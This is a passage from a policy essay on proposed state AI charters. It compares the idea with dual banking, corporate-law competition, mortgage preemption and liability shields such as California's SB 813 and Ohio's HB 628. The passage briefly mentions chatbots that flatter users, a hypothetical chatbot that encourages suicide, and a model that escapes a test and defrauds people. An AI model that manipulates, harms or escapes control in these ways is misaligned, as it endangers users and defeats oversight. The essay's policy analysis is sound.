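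Officials disagree about whose law should govern, and their positions partly reflect their jobs. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the regulators who charter and examine state banks, wants each state to control only the banks it charters, according to the National Law Review's *CSBS Supports DIDMCA Legislation as House Committee Prepares to Mark Up Bill* (2026). Eighteen Democratic attorneys general, whose offices protect borrowers, wrote to Congress in November to defend applying the law of the borrower's state. But attorneys general do not all agree. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fifteen States File Amicus Brief Supporting Challenge to Oregon's DIDMCA Opt-Out Law* (2026) lists Iowa among the banks' supporters, even though Iowa has had its own opt-out since 1980 and a former Iowa attorney general says the state enforced it successfully.

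A House bill introduced in March, the American Lending Fairness Act, would adopt the banks' position by limiting each state's opt-out to the banks it charters. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January.

The 1980 opt-out does not apply to federally chartered banks, so a state that opts out can put state banks at a disadvantage. Judge Veronica Rossman raised this point in her dissent from the panel's decision. Similarly, if Congress let states reject one another's AI charters but not federal ones, developers would have good reason to take the federal charter, and little competition would remain among the states.

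Companies without a charter might also borrow someone else's. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) describes "rent-a-bank" schemes, in which nonbank lenders make loans through an out-of-state bank at annual rates of 100 to 200 percent. The National Law Review's *18 State Democratic Attorneys General Urge Congress to Reject H.R. 7866* (2026), which sides with the banks, notes that the attorneys general object to the same practice. An app maker could similarly build on a chartered model and claim the model's protection for a product the grantor had never examined. Congress could prevent this by requiring each deployer to hold its own charter.

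### Grok in California

Suppose xAI charters Grok in Texas, as in Hodges and Cochrane's example, while California still enforces SB 243's rule that chatbots remind minors every three hours to take a break. The table shows which reminders a 15-year-old in Fresno would be entitled to under different charters and federal minimums.

| Texas charter | Federal minimum | Reminders required in Fresno |
|---|---|---|
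| Covers child safety, with a reminder every six hours | No reminder rule | Every six hours |
| Covers child safety, with no reminder rule | No reminder rule | Probably none |
| Does not cover child safety | No reminder rule | Every three hours, under California law |
| Covers child safety, with no reminder rule | Every six hours | Every six hours |
| Covers child safety, with no reminder rule | Every three hours | Every three hours |

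In all five cases, a competing chatbot without a charter would still have to give the reminder every three hours, even to a teenager who also uses the chartered company's app.

This outcome is probable rather than certain because the proposal does not define the "specific issues" a charter covers. If the issue is child safety as a whole, Texas has addressed it and chosen not to require break reminders, so California's rule does not apply. If the issue is break reminders alone, Texas has not addressed it, and California's rule still applies. *Smiley* suggests that companies will argue for the broader reading and that a regulator may accept it.

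A charter that left out child safety would give xAI much less. The company might still argue that part of California's notice falls under transparency, because SB 243 also requires operators to tell known minors that the chatbot is AI. A court could find that the charter displaces this disclosure but not the reminder to take a break. But Texas would have trouble omitting child safety, which is one of the proposal's six conditions.

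Under the dual charter, only Texas could exceed the federal minimum for Grok, whereas every state may exceed an ordinary federal floor. A federal rule requiring reminders every six hours would therefore help children in states that require none, but children in California who use Grok would be entitled to fewer reminders than before. To avoid that, Congress would have to make the minimum at least as strict as California's rule.

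### What the Constitution allows

Texas could not achieve these results alone. The Constitution requires states to give "full faith and credit" to one another's laws. But the Supreme Court held in Pacific Employers Insurance v. Industrial Accident Commission (1939) that a state need not replace its own statute with another state's on a matter it has the authority to regulate. The Court let California apply its own compensation law to an employee of a Massachusetts company who was injured while working in California.

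Without a federal statute, then, California can generally apply its chatbot law to Grok. The main constitutional limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, restrictions on state law that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court narrowed those restrictions in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all of the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the ban pressed farmers elsewhere to rebuild their barns. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, and five voted to uphold the dismissal of the producers' case.

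By the same reasoning, California could require break reminders for minors within its borders even if xAI found it simpler to show them to everyone. It could probably also allow a chatbot to be sold in California only if the developer trained the model in a certain way. It could not favor California developers over Texan ones. Most of the justices also kept a test under which courts can strike down a law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state. California also could not regulate a conversation between a Texan and Grok that had no connection to California. The Oregon clause that Judge Aiken blocked had a similar defect, because it covered deals made wholly outside the state.

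Some opponents of state AI laws want stricter limits. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that matters affecting the country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, so Congress's silence does not permit the states to act. That is hard to defend as a general rule after *Ross*, which let California regulate how farmers house pigs even though Congress had not. a16z is more moderate and accepts that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud.

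Congress can change this arrangement. In Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin (1946), the Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers, because Congress had authorized the states to tax and regulate insurance. Congress can therefore allow state measures that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. For example, it could let a state treat chartered developers better than others, or let it recognize only the charters of states that recognize its own.

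*Prudential* supports only part of the proposal. South Carolina was taxing business within its own borders, whereas a Texas charter would displace California law in California. To allow that, Congress would have to preempt state law, as it did for banks. The statute could give each chartered developer a federal right to offer its product under the rules of the government that chartered it. It would also comply with the Court's ban on directly forbidding states to legislate, because it would set the rights and duties of private companies.

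It is less clear whether Congress can let Texas keep changing rules that apply in California. South Dakota abolished its interest limits after *Marquette*, and the change affected borrowers across the country without a new vote in Congress. The Supreme Court has also allowed Congress to adopt each state's future criminal laws for federal land in that state. Congress could probably do the same for AI charters, but it would be giving states power over more than interest rates. A court might want the federal statute to define clearly which subjects a state's rules can cover and what minimum standards they must meet.

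Congress could not make any state grant charters. In New York v. United States (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to legislate or to run a federal program, and it later extended that rule to orders to state officers. Congress could offer money to states that set up charter offices, and a federal charter would remain available where none did. But a state that refused to take part would still be bound by other states' charters, because its courts must follow valid federal law. California, for example, could issue no charters and still lose the power to apply its stricter rules to Grok. Michigan was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it kept its limit on card interest and its banks moved their card business elsewhere.

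## What competition between regulators has done in corporate law and banking

Hodges and Cochrane expect competition among grantors to produce better rules. Legal scholars have argued for fifty years about whether competition has improved corporate law. Banking offers more useful evidence, because economists have compared how different regulators treat the same bank and measured what happened when one regulator freed its banks from rules that competing banks still had to follow.

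### Two predictions about competing charters

The argument for competition depends on three premises: grantors want charter holders because they bring fees, jobs or influence; companies apply where the rules suit them best; and good rules attract more companies than bad ones do. If all three are true, states can arrive at better rules without anyone knowing in advance which rules are best. A state with clumsy rules loses applicants and so has a reason to improve its rules, while a state that finds a less intrusive way to check users' ages gains applicants until other states copy it.

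Opponents of this view, who predict a race to the bottom, agree that grantors want to issue charters and that companies compare rules, but deny that good rules attract companies. They argue that a rule protecting other people usually costs the company money, so the company will prefer a government that omits the rule, and governments that want the company will omit it. A grantor can also be lenient without changing its rules, by examining companies rarely or overlooking problems it finds. Choosing a grantor for either kind of leniency is called charter shopping.

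The disagreement is mainly about whether choosing weak rules hurts a company's business. A developer would have reason to seek a strict charter if parents and schools avoided chatbots from developers with lenient charters, or if insurers charged more to cover those chatbots. But customers who trust flattering chatbots more, as users in the Stanford research did, will not push developers toward a charter that restricts flattery.

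### Why few states compete with Delaware

William Cary, a Columbia law professor, argued in 1974 that competition among states for incorporations had produced laws that favor managers over shareholders, because managers decide where a company incorporates. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for a company's shares if the law governing it lets managers exploit them, so managers who need capital or fear a takeover should prefer law that protects shareholders. In 1985 Roberta Romano offered evidence supporting Winter.

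The two camps have since moved closer together. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, notes that even Lucian Bebchuk, the leading pessimist, expects companies to choose a law that favors managers only when the loss to shareholders is not excessive. Prominent optimists concede that managers regularly choose protection from hostile takeovers at shareholders' expense. Positions this close are hard to distinguish with the data. Share prices rise by about 1 percent when a company announces a move to another state, but shareholders must approve such moves, so the increase may show only that they reject harmful ones. A study of mergers that moved companies into or out of Delaware law found no difference in returns.

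Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, questioned whether most states want to attract incorporations at all. They calculated how much a year each state would collect from a hypothetical public company with $600 million in assets that incorporated there but did no business in the state. Delaware would collect $150,000, Georgia $5,000, and every other state less than $1,000, with Texas collecting nothing. Nevada, which many considered Delaware's main rival, earned at most $17,000 a year in report fees from about 200 public companies with headquarters elsewhere.

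No other state had built anything like Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges specialize in corporate disputes. Doing so would take a constitutional amendment in most states, and trial lawyers would probably oppose a court without juries. Kahan and Kamar concluded that only Delaware makes a serious effort to attract public companies, but Romano maintains that several states are trying.

In 2003, Nevada gave itself a larger financial stake in attracting corporations by raising its maximum annual tax on them from $85 to $11,100. Research by Michal Barzuza, which Kahan describes, found that Nevada attracts companies looking for extremely lax law. Nevada is the clearest example of a new competitor, although it wins only about 6 to 7 percent of the companies that incorporate outside their home state.

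Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package, a decision that Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed. Delaware's legislature then passed, in 2025, what the Columbia Law Review article *State Competition* calls the most sweeping amendments to its corporate law in fifty years. The act, SB 21, protects most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from legal challenge if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders approves them. Delaware's courts had required both approvals before they would defer to the company. The act also narrowed the records that shareholders can demand to see.

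Texas passed its own statute, SB 29, two months later. It lets a public company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, set as high as 3 percent of its shares, before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted a 3 percent minimum within days, which at its market value meant a stake of more than $30 billion.

Both legislatures made it harder for shareholders to sue. Supporters can answer that shareholders also pay for weak lawsuits, so the changes may not have hurt investors. The Delaware act is still a warning about how charter grantors behave when companies threaten to leave. *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that history makes a mass departure less likely than the act's supporters claimed. If so, one famous company's exit and the fear that others would follow were enough to change the law in Delaware, where about half of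 American public companies are incorporated.

Corporate law is a weak precedent for the hopeful view of AI charters even if Winter and Romano are right. Their argument depends on share prices, and people harmed by a chatbot have no comparable price they can affect. According to *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026), there is also virtually no scholarship on whether a company's choice of state can encourage or deter violations of laws that protect people outside the company.

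Kahan and Kamar's finding also suggests that few states would take part. Delaware can spread the cost of its expert court over many thousands of companies, but a state that chartered frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen large applicants to pay for its testing staff. Developers would probably be left to choose between the federal government and one or two states. A state might still compete in the hope of gaining data centers and jobs, much as South Dakota sought jobs when it attracted Citibank's card business, but it would then have more reason to please the company than to examine it.

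### Two examiners for the same bank

An American bank can get its charter from the federal government or from a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. A state bank answers to the state that chartered it and normally also to a federal supervisor, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it has not. Hodges and Cochrane's proposal includes no such federal supervisor, so a developer with a Texas charter would answer to Texas alone unless Congress added one.

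Defenders of this dual system say that state examiners know local conditions, that competition pushes regulators to drop unnecessary rules, and that a bank can escape an overbearing supervisor. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 that regulators were competing to be lax.

It is hard to tell who is right by comparing state banks with national banks, because banks choose their charters. If banks under one regulator fail more often, the regulator may be lenient, or riskier banks may have chosen it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, working paper 2012, journal version 2014) avoids this problem by comparing how state and federal examiners rated the same bank. Under a 1994 law, the two alternate at many state banks every 12 or 18 months, and the bank does not choose who comes next. The banks studied made up about 80 percent of American commercial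 banks by number and 30 percent by assets.

Each examination ends in a rating from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one close to failure. Examiners base it on the bank's capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank, and the state examiners who followed them did not systematically reverse the downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits under federal examination, and some of these changes began before the scheduled federal visit.

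State and federal examiners were applying identical rules, so regulators can be lenient through supervision alone, and nobody would see it by reading the statutes.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks failed or nearly failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts. They found no sign that tougher supervision reduced new lending. The link to failures is weaker evidence than the rotation results because it compares different states rather than different examiners at the same bank. A state with a collapsing housing market might have both more failures and officials reluctant to make things worse.

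One possible reason for the leniency is that state banks pay examination fees to their state regulator but not to the federal one, so the state regulator loses those fees when a bank leaves. Consistent with this, the gap between state and federal examiners was wider for larger banks. The economists call their evidence on this point suggestive.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) sent the economists a seven-page rebuttal. It made several objections:

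- State and federal agencies share information and often send examiners to the same examination, so a rating does not belong to one of them alone.
- A harsher rating is not necessarily a more accurate one, and a good examiner may fix a problem without a downgrade.
- In 86 percent of the observations the federal examiner came from the FDIC, which was quicker than the states both to downgrade banks and to upgrade them.
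- The paper opens with the collapse of Washington Mutual, a savings institution that no state supervised, and ignores the huge federally supervised banks that needed public rescue in 2008.

The point about cooperation is a weak defense of the states. If both agencies contributed to every rating, the ratings should have depended less on which agency was in charge, yet a large difference remained. The point about the FDIC is stronger, because an agency that moves ratings more often in both directions may be more decisive rather than stricter. The rebuttal is also right that a downgrade does not prove the earlier rating was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues themselves wrote that it is hard to say how strict a supervisor ought to be.

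Their central result, that the examiner's employer affects the rating, still seems sound, and it probably applies even more strongly to AI. Bank examiners have detailed manuals, a common rating scale and long experience, and they still differed by a factor of two. Methods for testing frontier models are much newer. A state examiner could conclude that a chatbot handles distressed teenagers well enough and a federal examiner could disagree, both in good faith.

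A lenient grantor would also be harder to detect. The economists needed thousands of banks and a rotation between federal and state examiners, which Congress had created to spare banks from two examinations in one year. With only a handful of developers, each under its own grantor, no statistical comparison could distinguish a lenient examiner from a safe company. Congress could reduce this problem by having federal and state examiners alternate at each chartered developer, as they do at state banks.

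### The mortgage rule of 2004

Congress set national minimum standards for expensive mortgages in 1994, and many states later went further. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive law against predatory lending in 1999, and by 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws of this kind. These laws restricted practices such as charging borrowers a penalty for repaying early or lending without checking whether they could repay.

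In January 2004 the OCC issued a rule that exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on credit terms, including these. State banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey them. This created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare lenders that were exempt with lenders that were not, before and after the rule, in states with and without strong laws.

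In *The Preemption Effect*, a University of North Carolina report, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) did this with about 1.1 million mortgages. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other differences.

For fixed-rate refinancing, for example, the odds of default on a national bank's loan before the OCC's rule were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterward they were only 14 percent lower, so the relative odds had risen by about a third. Part of that increase came from a mortgage market that was deteriorating for everyone. To remove that part, the researchers divided the change at national banks by the change at independent mortgage companies, which state law still covered. That left a 20 percent increase,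 which they attributed to the rule.

The effect was much narrower than the report's summary suggests. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the increase was about 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for loans made in 2005 and 2006. For home purchases, national banks did about as well as the independent companies or slightly better. Ding and colleagues think this is because many state laws were stricter on refinancing, so the rule removed less protection from home buyers. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results for adjustable-rate refinancing well. The sample also contained only riskier mortgages that lenders had sold to investors.

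*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) compares counties where national banks had a large share of the mortgage market with counties where their share was small. The rule should have had more effect where the share was large. Because those counties might have been different anyway, Di Maggio and Kermani subtracted the difference between similar pairs of counties in states without strong laws, where the rule changed little.

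They estimate that the rule increased annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006 in the counties where national banks were most important, compared with those where they were least important. House prices grew about 3.3 percentage points a year faster, and employment in local services rose 2.2 percent. All three then fell sharply. Late payments were about 30 percent lower during the boom, because borrowers in trouble could easily get more credit, and higher by a similar amount in the recession.

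For several years, then, the rule looked like a success judged by its results. Lending, house prices and jobs were up, and fewer borrowers were behind on their loans. An AI grantor that relaxed its rules could look just as successful if the harm took years to appear, and other grantors would face pressure to copy it in the meantime.

The rule also gave lenders a reason to change regulators. Ding and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after it took effect, and that national banks expanded in subprime lending partly by buying independent mortgage companies. But most of the damage came from changes in how existing national banks behaved. An earlier draft by Di Maggio and Kermani (2015) shows that national banks were strong in almost exactly the same counties in 2005 as in 2003, which suggests there was no rush to new charters. Counting charter switches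 therefore misses part of the problem, because a regulator can also lower its standards for companies it already charters.

Defenders of the OCC reply that national banks made too few of the bad loans to have caused the crisis. Bailey, in *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption*, notes that lenders under state jurisdiction made 72 percent of subprime and other riskier mortgages from 2005 to 2007, while national banks and their subsidiaries made 12 percent. Bailey calls these data independent. They came from a private company, but she takes them from a statement by John Dugan, who then headed the OCC.

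Bailey's figures are good evidence against the claim that the OCC caused the national crisis. They do not contradict Ding and colleagues, who asked whether the rule made national banks' own loans riskier. They also cover the whole country, including states with weak laws or none. In the states with strong laws, lenders exempt from those laws, including federal savings institutions that another agency had exempted in 1996, increased their share of high-cost loans from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007. Bailey's figures are also evidence against the view that states regulate well if Washington leaves them alone, since the states had full authority over most of the lenders that did the damage.

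Neither level of government is always the more lenient one. State examiners were easier on banks in the rotation study, but in mortgages a federal agency removed the protection. A dual charter would let a developer choose whichever level was more lenient at the time.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which ended the exemption for subsidiaries of national banks and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised Washington Mutual. The OCC can now displace a state consumer finance law only case by case, usually by showing that the law prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's powers. Congress also required mortgage lenders nationwide to check that borrowers can repay, and it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau while letting states adopt stricter rules than the Bureau's. To limit charter shopping, the act generally bars a bank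 under a serious enforcement order from changing its charter unless its current regulator accepts a plan to address the problem. Without a similar rule for AI charters, a developer facing enforcement in Ohio could apply for a charter in Texas.

The argument over the OCC continues. In 2026 the agency finalized a rule that overrides state laws requiring banks to pay interest on escrow accounts, which hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance. American Banker's *OCC finalizes rule preempting state escrow interest* describes the rule as part of a wider Trump administration effort to expand preemption. Opponents again pointed to the 2008 crisis, according to Bloomberg Law's *States, Consumers Blast OCC Push to Preempt Mortgage Escrow Laws*. A federal appeals court ruled in May that federal law preempts New York's escrow law, but Mondaq's *OCC Finalizes Rules Confirming Preemption of State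 Mortgage Interest on Escrow Laws* (2026) reports that the appeals courts are split. Congress can limit a charter grantor's power to exempt its companies from other governments' rules, but the grantor will keep testing that limit.

### What a federal minimum can prevent

Hodges and Cochrane propose national minimum protections to counter a race to the bottom. Congress included such protections in its newest dual system, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which governs payment stablecoins. These are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer must hold a dollar of cash, Treasury bills or other safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish the makeup of those reserves every month.

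A stablecoin issuer can choose state regulation if it is not a subsidiary of a federally regulated bank, it has no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding, and the state's system is "substantially similar" to the federal one. The state must certify that its system qualifies, and a committee of federal officials led by the Treasury secretary reviews the certification. An issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to move to federal standards, which federal and state regulators then enforce together. If it does not move, it must stop issuing new stablecoins until it is back under the limit, unless federal regulators grant a waiver.

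The size limit keeps the largest issuers from playing states against one another. Congress could set a similar limit for AI charters by requiring the large developers that state frontier laws already single out to take a federal charter. The companies behind the best-known chatbots would then all have the same grantor, and state charters would remain only for smaller companies. This would prevent the dangerous kind of competition, largely by stopping states from competing to charter the large developers.

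The similarity test protects no one if federal officials apply it loosely, but if they apply it strictly, states can offer little that the federal government does not, and the experiments that Hodges and Cochrane want become impossible. The test also works best on rules that officials can compare on paper. It is much easier to check whether a state requires full reserves than whether its examiners will object when reserves fall short, and the rotation study found that examiners applying the same rules differed widely. A similarity test for AI charters would therefore have to cover the number of examiners, their access to models and their record of enforcement.

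The act has to take effect by January 2027, so there is no record yet of how states and issuers behave under it. But companies quickly found a gap. The act forbids issuers to pay people interest for holding their stablecoins, yet it does not clearly stop a cryptocurrency exchange from paying them a "reward" for the same thing. By August 2025 banking groups were asking Congress to close the gap.

Mortgage lenders had done the same on a larger scale. The 1994 federal minimum was in force throughout the subprime boom, but it applied only to loans above certain interest rates and fees. Congress set those thresholds so high that the minimum covered about 1 percent of subprime mortgages. Ding and colleagues add that lenders made virtually no loans above the thresholds in the years the study covered.

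A better minimum can also redirect competition instead of stopping it. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, studied lenders that the OCC had not exempted from state law. State law barred these lenders from matching the national banks' early-repayment penalties, so they turned to risky features that it did not directly restrict. They became 7 percent more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4 to 5 percent more likely to make loans that delayed repayment of the principal. This happened mainly in counties where national banks had a large market share, and not where their share was small. These lenders' mortgages also became 3.5 percent more likely to default in the more competitive counties.

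This finding matters because a lenient charter could make chatbots worse even for people who never use a chartered one. If a charter let a chatbot keep teenagers talking longer, a competitor under ordinary state law would lose users to it. The competitor might respond with whatever its own state had not yet restricted, such as more flattering answers or more frequent notifications.

A minimum for AI charters would need to leave less room than these did. Congress could forbid a list of harmful features, but developers can change a chatbot's behavior in weeks, far faster than Congress can amend the list. It could instead set a standard for results, such as a limit on how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers to simulated users in crisis. Grantors would then compete over how to reach the standard. They could still compete by choosing easy tests, so Congress would have to assign the testing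 to someone independent of both grantors and developers.

### When there are only a few applicants

Delaware can lose Tesla and keep most of its revenue, but a grantor with three or four developers could lose a quarter or more of its fees, and much of its reason to exist, when one left. The closest banking parallel is Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue in the years before the bank failed, according to a Senate investigation, though the agency still had hundreds of other institutions. Congress could weaken the pressure to keep each developer by paying for examinations from a common fund, so that a grantor's budget did not depend on which charter a developer held.

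A developer's threat to leave would also be more believable than a bank's. A bank that changes its charter has to consider its branches, its depositors and, often, a new federal supervisor. A developer could move its AI charter from Texas to Ohio without moving an employee or changing its model. Congress could make switching harder by imposing a waiting period or letting the old grantor finish its investigations first.

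One benefit to the public of having so few companies is that people would notice if OpenAI left a strict grantor for a lenient one. Borrowers in 2005 could not easily learn which of hundreds of lenders the OCC had exempted, but reporters, researchers and state attorneys general constantly watch the few famous AI developers. Tesla's move was just as visible as OpenAI's would be, though, and Delaware's legislature came under the most public pressure. It changed its law to keep other companies from following Tesla.

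## Liability protection as the reward for opting in

Hodges and Cochrane propose giving chartered companies some protection from civil liability, in addition to relief from other states' stricter rules. People injured by a company would lose claims they could otherwise bring, and how much they lose depends on the form of the protection.

### What an injured person keeps

Someone who sues a company over an injury usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The plaintiff must show that both are more likely than not. In some product cases, the company is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was.

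A legislature can weaken these claims in several ways. In the table, a jury would, without such limits, award $5 million to the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot's answers and $5 million to a retiree whom a criminal defrauded with the chatbot's help. In every case, the retiree could still sue the criminal, but would collect only if the criminal could be found and had money.

| Protection | How it works | The teenager's family | The defrauded retiree |
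|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Ends the claim even if the company was careless, usually with an exception for intentional harm | Nothing | Nothing from the company |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the company was careful until the plaintiff proves otherwise | $5 million if the proof is good enough | $5 million if the proof is good enough |
| Damages cap, here $1 million | Limits the award but leaves the claim | $1 million | $1 million |
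| Protection from misuse claims | Ends claims over what users do with the model | $5 million, unless the teenager's own conduct counts as misuse | Nothing from the company |

How much a presumption protects a company depends on the evidence needed to rebut it. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that ordinary evidence can rebut changes little. One that requires much stronger proof can defeat most claims. The wording matters too, because a presumption that the company took care might not affect a strict liability claim, which does not depend on care.

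Many states already cap punitive damages, as well as noneconomic damages for losses such as pain and grief. A cap on noneconomic damages is especially hard on parents whose child has died, since they can seldom claim much in lost wages.

The reach of protection from misuse claims depends on the definition of misuse, though it looks like the narrowest of the four protections. Suppose a teenager obtains dangerous advice by telling a chatbot that he is writing a story. The company could call that misuse. His parents could answer that teenagers often try such tricks and that a careful company would have prepared for this one. If the charter statute didn't settle whether this counts as misuse, the first court to hear such a case would have to decide.

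### Ball's private overseers

Ball gives the most detailed account of how developers could accept oversight in exchange for liability protection. He agrees that a developer should pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to making developers pay for their customers' wrongdoing. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the criminal used, and that nobody sues a power company because a customer misused electricity.

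Negligence depends partly on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and Ball argues that almost any misuse of a human-level AI is foreseeable because intelligence is involved in everything people do. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries.

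The comparison with telephones is weaker than the point about cost, because a telephone company carries its callers' words, while a chatbot composes its own and can refuse a request. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Telephone and power companies cannot decline that regulation, but AI developers under his proposal could decline oversight and stay exposed to lawsuits.

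His system would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer that opts in chooses a body, which certifies it and audits it once a year.
3. While certified, the developer is protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
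4. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means far more careless than ordinary negligence requires.

The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of its models and for violating statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, so a state attorney general could sue a certified company for deceiving users. The retiree in the table would lose a claim for ordinary carelessness but could still sue a developer that recklessly ignored fraud on its service.

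Ball expects the private bodies to compete, but he doesn't want them to compete by being lenient. The commission would audit each body before renewing its license and could revoke the license of one that had, for example, ignored violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection. If a lax body certified Companies A and B and B's model caused a major disaster, A would lose its protection too, so both companies would have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. Ball also suggests making the bodies' staff sell their investments in AI companies, limiting how many of them come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the boards.

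Collective punishment may work poorly as a deterrent in an industry this small. If one lenient body had certified three of the largest developers, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. The threat would be least believable when the most companies had chosen the lenient body. Each company would also have to judge how strictly the body was treating its competitors, which would be unlikely to share their audit results.

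Ball also offers milder versions of the protection. It could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would have only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. Alternatively, a presumption could replace the full protection and cover every kind of tort claim, though Ball thinks some companies would then decline to join.

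### How California's bill lost its shield

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, when he wrote the paper. In 2025 Fathom sponsored a similar California bill, SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defense, meaning that a company sued over an injury could defeat the claim by proving that its product was certified when the injury occurred.

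This went much further than Ball's plan. It covered all personal injury and property damage except from intentional misconduct, whether or not a user had misused the product, and it protected companies that deployed a product as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the result "near total immunity" and gave two examples. If a company put cars on the road after noticing serious faults in their certified self-driving software, and one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. If a certified companion chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the family would lose even the right to sue that SB 243, then still a bill, would create.

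A coalition of opponents that included the Children's Advocacy Institute also argued that withdrawing approval might come too late, because a developer could keep its defense while the attorney general was already acting against its certifier. The committee worried that certifiers would lower their standards to win customers. Fathom had an interest of its own. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify.

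The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill despite its generous liability shield, complaining that its criteria were vague and that the industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill because of the shield. They argued that a company can already tell a court that it followed good safety standards, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a company followed bad ones.

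McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a presumption of reasonable care that protected only developers and that a plaintiff could rebut with admissible evidence. The bill still did not pass that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom planned to try again in California and elsewhere in 2026, with changes to the type of legal protection and other provisions. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman expected the idea to spread from state to state and become national without a federal law.

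California adopted the private assessors Fathom wanted, but not the liability protection. The bill's January 5, 2026 version, summarized in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), assigned the work to a new state commission, renamed the assessors independent verification organizations (IVOs), and dropped the presumption. Fathom kept sponsoring the bill, and several AI safety groups supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators later removed the commission, and Governor Newsom signed the bill in September.

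The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for IVOs. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already consider such evidence, so a company that opts in gains little in court.

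Ohio's HB 628 has kept a strong liability shield. Companies would have a "rebuttable presumption against liability" if an IVO had verified the product and the injury arose from a risk it had verified (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). A company whose chatbot had passed only a cybersecurity review would have no protection in a suicide case.

Where the presumption did apply, though, it would come close to immunity. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than usual, that the company had committed one of a few listed kinds of misconduct and that this had caused the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks from it and ignoring its instructions. It does not include ordinary carelessness, so a careless company that was honest and cooperative with its IVO would win. As of May 2026 the bill had not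 left committee in the Ohio House.

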